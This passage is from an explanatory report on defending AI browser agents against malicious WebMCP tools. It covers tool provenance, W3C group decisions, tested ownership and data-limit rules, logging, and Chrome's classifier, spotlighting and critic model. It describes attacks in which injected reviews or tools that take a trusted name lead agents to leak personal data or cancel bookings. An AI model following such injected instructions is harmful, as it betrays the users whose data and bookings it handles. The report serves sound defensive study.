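Lee and colleagues recommend two additions to WebMCP. First, the browser would record which script registered each tool. A page's own code can't do this reliably, because another script in the page can fake the information. Second, sites would declare which suppliers may register tools, just as a Content Security Policy declares which scripts may run. Sites would need to declare this because the browser can detect that the restaurant loaded the advertising script, but not whether the restaurant trusts it to handle bookings.

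Together, these additions would let an agent ignore any tool from `ads.example`. They would work less well for sites that combine their own code and their suppliers' code into one file, as many do, because the browser would treat it all as one script. Nobody has tested either one.

In May, the community group made a narrower decision that `getTools` would return each tool's window or origin, according to minutes from W3C. This would let an agent distinguish the restaurant's `book_table` from an embedded partner's tool of the same name. In February, the group discussed letting sites choose which agents could use their tools, but Dominic Farolino doubted that browsers could enforce this. Minutes from W3C (2026) record the reason as "it is all first-party script".

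MCP servers are easier to identify than third-party scripts in a web page because each server has its own connection that the agent can check, while a script has none. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that an AI application verify a signed clearance for each server, allow only the tools on a fixed list for that server, and record the decision before any call.

### Four ways to secure the list of tools

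In June, two months before WebMCP-Phalanx, the same team proposed four directions for making tools safer and built simple versions of two. WebMCP-Phalanx later took up parts of the other two.

| Direction | June proposal | Tested in June? | In WebMCP-Phalanx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool identity | A permanent identifier tied to the tool's origin, frame and registering script | Yes, with simulated origins | A credential for each tool, which doesn't identify the script |
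| Lifecycle | Any removal, replacement or edit cancels the agent's plan or triggers a new check | No | Removal of old tools when the view changes |
| Data limits | Tools declare what data they need and where they send it; third-party tools get no sensitive data by default | Yes, with simulated origins | Monitoring of requests, without a limit on inputs |
| Logging and consent | A record of registrations, changes and calls, with user approval for risky actions | No | An untested consent screen, and no full log |

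Lee and colleagues tested an ownership rule against replacement attacks. The rule rejected any second tool that had the same name as the first but came from a different origin. They also intercepted calls to third-party tools and restricted which input fields those tools could receive. With that restriction in place, no attack using a misleading description succeeded, and agents completed about as many tasks as before.

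Agents still called the malicious tools in most of these runs, but no data reached the attacker. A limit on data can therefore protect the customer even when the model has been fooled, so it may be the most valuable of the four. But it works only if the system can identify third-party tools, which the June tests made possible by giving the attacker's tools a different origin in the simulation. On a real page, the advertising script has the restaurant's origin, so neither rule would apply to it. WebMCP-Phalanx's trust levels failed against injections because it used no such labels.

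As described, the identity rule favors whichever tool registers first. In one of the two replacement attacks, the malicious tool registered first, so the rule should have kept out the legitimate tool instead. The paper reports that the attack failed but doesn't explain why. Perhaps the simulation reserved the name for the site's own origin.

The same team designed these defenses and the attacks used to test them, and no independent test of WebMCP-Phalanx seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The researchers argue that a browser could do better than their results show, because it has more control over the page than a polyfill does. This is plausible for the credentials but less persuasive for the quarantine model, which could face injections the team didn't test.

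### What a log would record

A log could help people notice an attack that leaves the customer's booking intact, though it wouldn't stop the attack. An investigator could start from a record showing that a script added a tool shortly before the agent sent that tool a phone number.

Current browsers keep part of such a record. According to Parker, Gemini in Chrome shows each of its steps in a work log. The record in the June proposal would also cover every registration, removal and edit. To help against a compromised script, it would have to identify the script as well as the origin.

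Sites also want records of how their tools are used. At the community group's August meeting, Yoav Weiss asked how a site could find out whether its tools worked well and whether users got what they wanted. According to W3C minutes, Weiss thought a `toolactivated` event could cover some of this, and Farolino preferred a broader reporting system that wasn't specific to WebMCP. Farolino had told the group in April that the prototype also lets a running tool see which origin called it, according to that meeting's W3C minutes. A payment company could use that to log which sites call its `pay_deposit` tool.

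Logs become harder to interpret when one agent passes work to another. Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026), in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, list provenance and traceability among the open problems for agents on the web. They want monitoring to trace who delegated each task, so that someone can block or undo a harmful step. If a travel agent's AI asks a restaurant-booking service to reserve a table, a log on the restaurant's page would show only the booking service.

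### Fixed rules and model judgments in Chrome's advice

Chrome for Developers divides its advice to agent builders into fixed rules, which give the same result every time, and measures that depend on a model, which can fail unpredictably, but several measures combine the two. The table compares them with the main rules from WebMCP-Phalanx.

| Measure | What software enforces | What depends on a model |
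|---|---|---|
| Credentials for changing tools | The browser refuses scripts without the right credential | Nothing |
| Length limits | The agent's software rejects text that is too long | Nothing |
| Marking untrusted text | The software adds the marks | Whether the agent ignores instructions in marked text |
| Classifier | The software withholds text or blocks an action after a detection | Whether the text counts as an injection |
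| Critic | The software stops a rejected call | Whether the call fits the user's request |
| No calls before all checks finish | The software holds back every call | Whether each definition passes |

Fixed rules, such as length limits, are easier to test but protect only against what they cover. Chrome for Developers recommends that tool authors keep names to 30 characters, tool descriptions to 500, input descriptions to 150 and each result to about 1,500. A browser will accept a description that exceeds the recommended length, but an agent may reject it. Agent builders should set their own limit on results and reject any that exceed it.

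Length limits give attackers less room and keep the model from losing track of a long conversation. A 500-character limit would have excluded the very long description that Lee and colleagues tested in June, but their short description fooled agents more often. Limits also constrain honest sites, so a restaurant with hundreds of reviews would have to return a few at a time.

Marking untrusted text, which Google calls *spotlighting*, helps the model distinguish information from instructions. The agent's software can put tags around a tool's result, which adds few tokens, but attackers may be able to imitate the tags. The software can also encode the text in Base64, which hides any fake tags but uses about a third more tokens. In either case, the agent's builder has to instruct the model to treat the marked text only as information, and the model may still follow instructions in that text.

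Chrome's guide lists respect for the untrusted-content label among its fixed rules, but this seems to overstate how reliably the label is respected, since it works partly through instructions to the model. The guide's sample instruction is safer because it treats everything from WebMCP as untrusted, even results without the label.

A *classifier* is a model trained to recognize injections. Chrome for Developers recommends scanning the page and all tool descriptions with one before the agent calls any tool, which resembles the timing rule from WebMCP-Phalanx. The agent should also scan each result. If the classifier detects an injection, the agent's main model should get an error message instead of the text.

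Gemini in Chrome instead runs its classifier at the same time as the main model, so the main model may already have read the injection when the classifier detects it. Chrome then blocks actions based on that text. Running the two together saves time, but the injected text may stay in the conversation, which caused the problem in the bank-transfer test. Parker acknowledges that the classifier "cannot flag everything".

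### A critic that doesn't read the page

The last of Chrome's checks is a *critic*, a second model that compares each planned action with the user's request. Google calls it the User Alignment Critic. It receives a description of the action but none of the page's unfiltered content, so an injected review can't manipulate it directly. If it rejects an action, it gives the main model feedback for a new plan. After repeated failures, the main model can return control to the user. Google Cloud describes the same critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature.

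The quarantine model in WebMCP-Phalanx scans the suspect text for an attack, so it might miss a well-disguised injection. Google's critic looks only at what the agent plans to do, so it can catch an unexpected action without identifying the cause. For example, if an injected review makes the agent try to cancel next week's booking, the critic can flag the cancellation because the customer asked only for a table on Friday.

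An agent could use both approaches, but there is little public evidence of how well either works in real browsers. Parker writes that Google measures attack success with automated tests on malicious sites and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches. He doesn't publish the success rates or how often the critic blocks something the user wanted.

The critic is also better suited to clicks than to page tools. For tools, Chrome for Developers recommends that a critic compare the user's request with the tool's name and inputs, and enforce the rule about sharing only necessary personal details. But the tool's name comes from whoever registered it, so the critic isn't fully isolated from the page's text. If a malicious script has taken the name `book_table`, the critic receives a booking tool's name, the right date and the customer's own phone number, none of which is grounds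 for rejecting the call.
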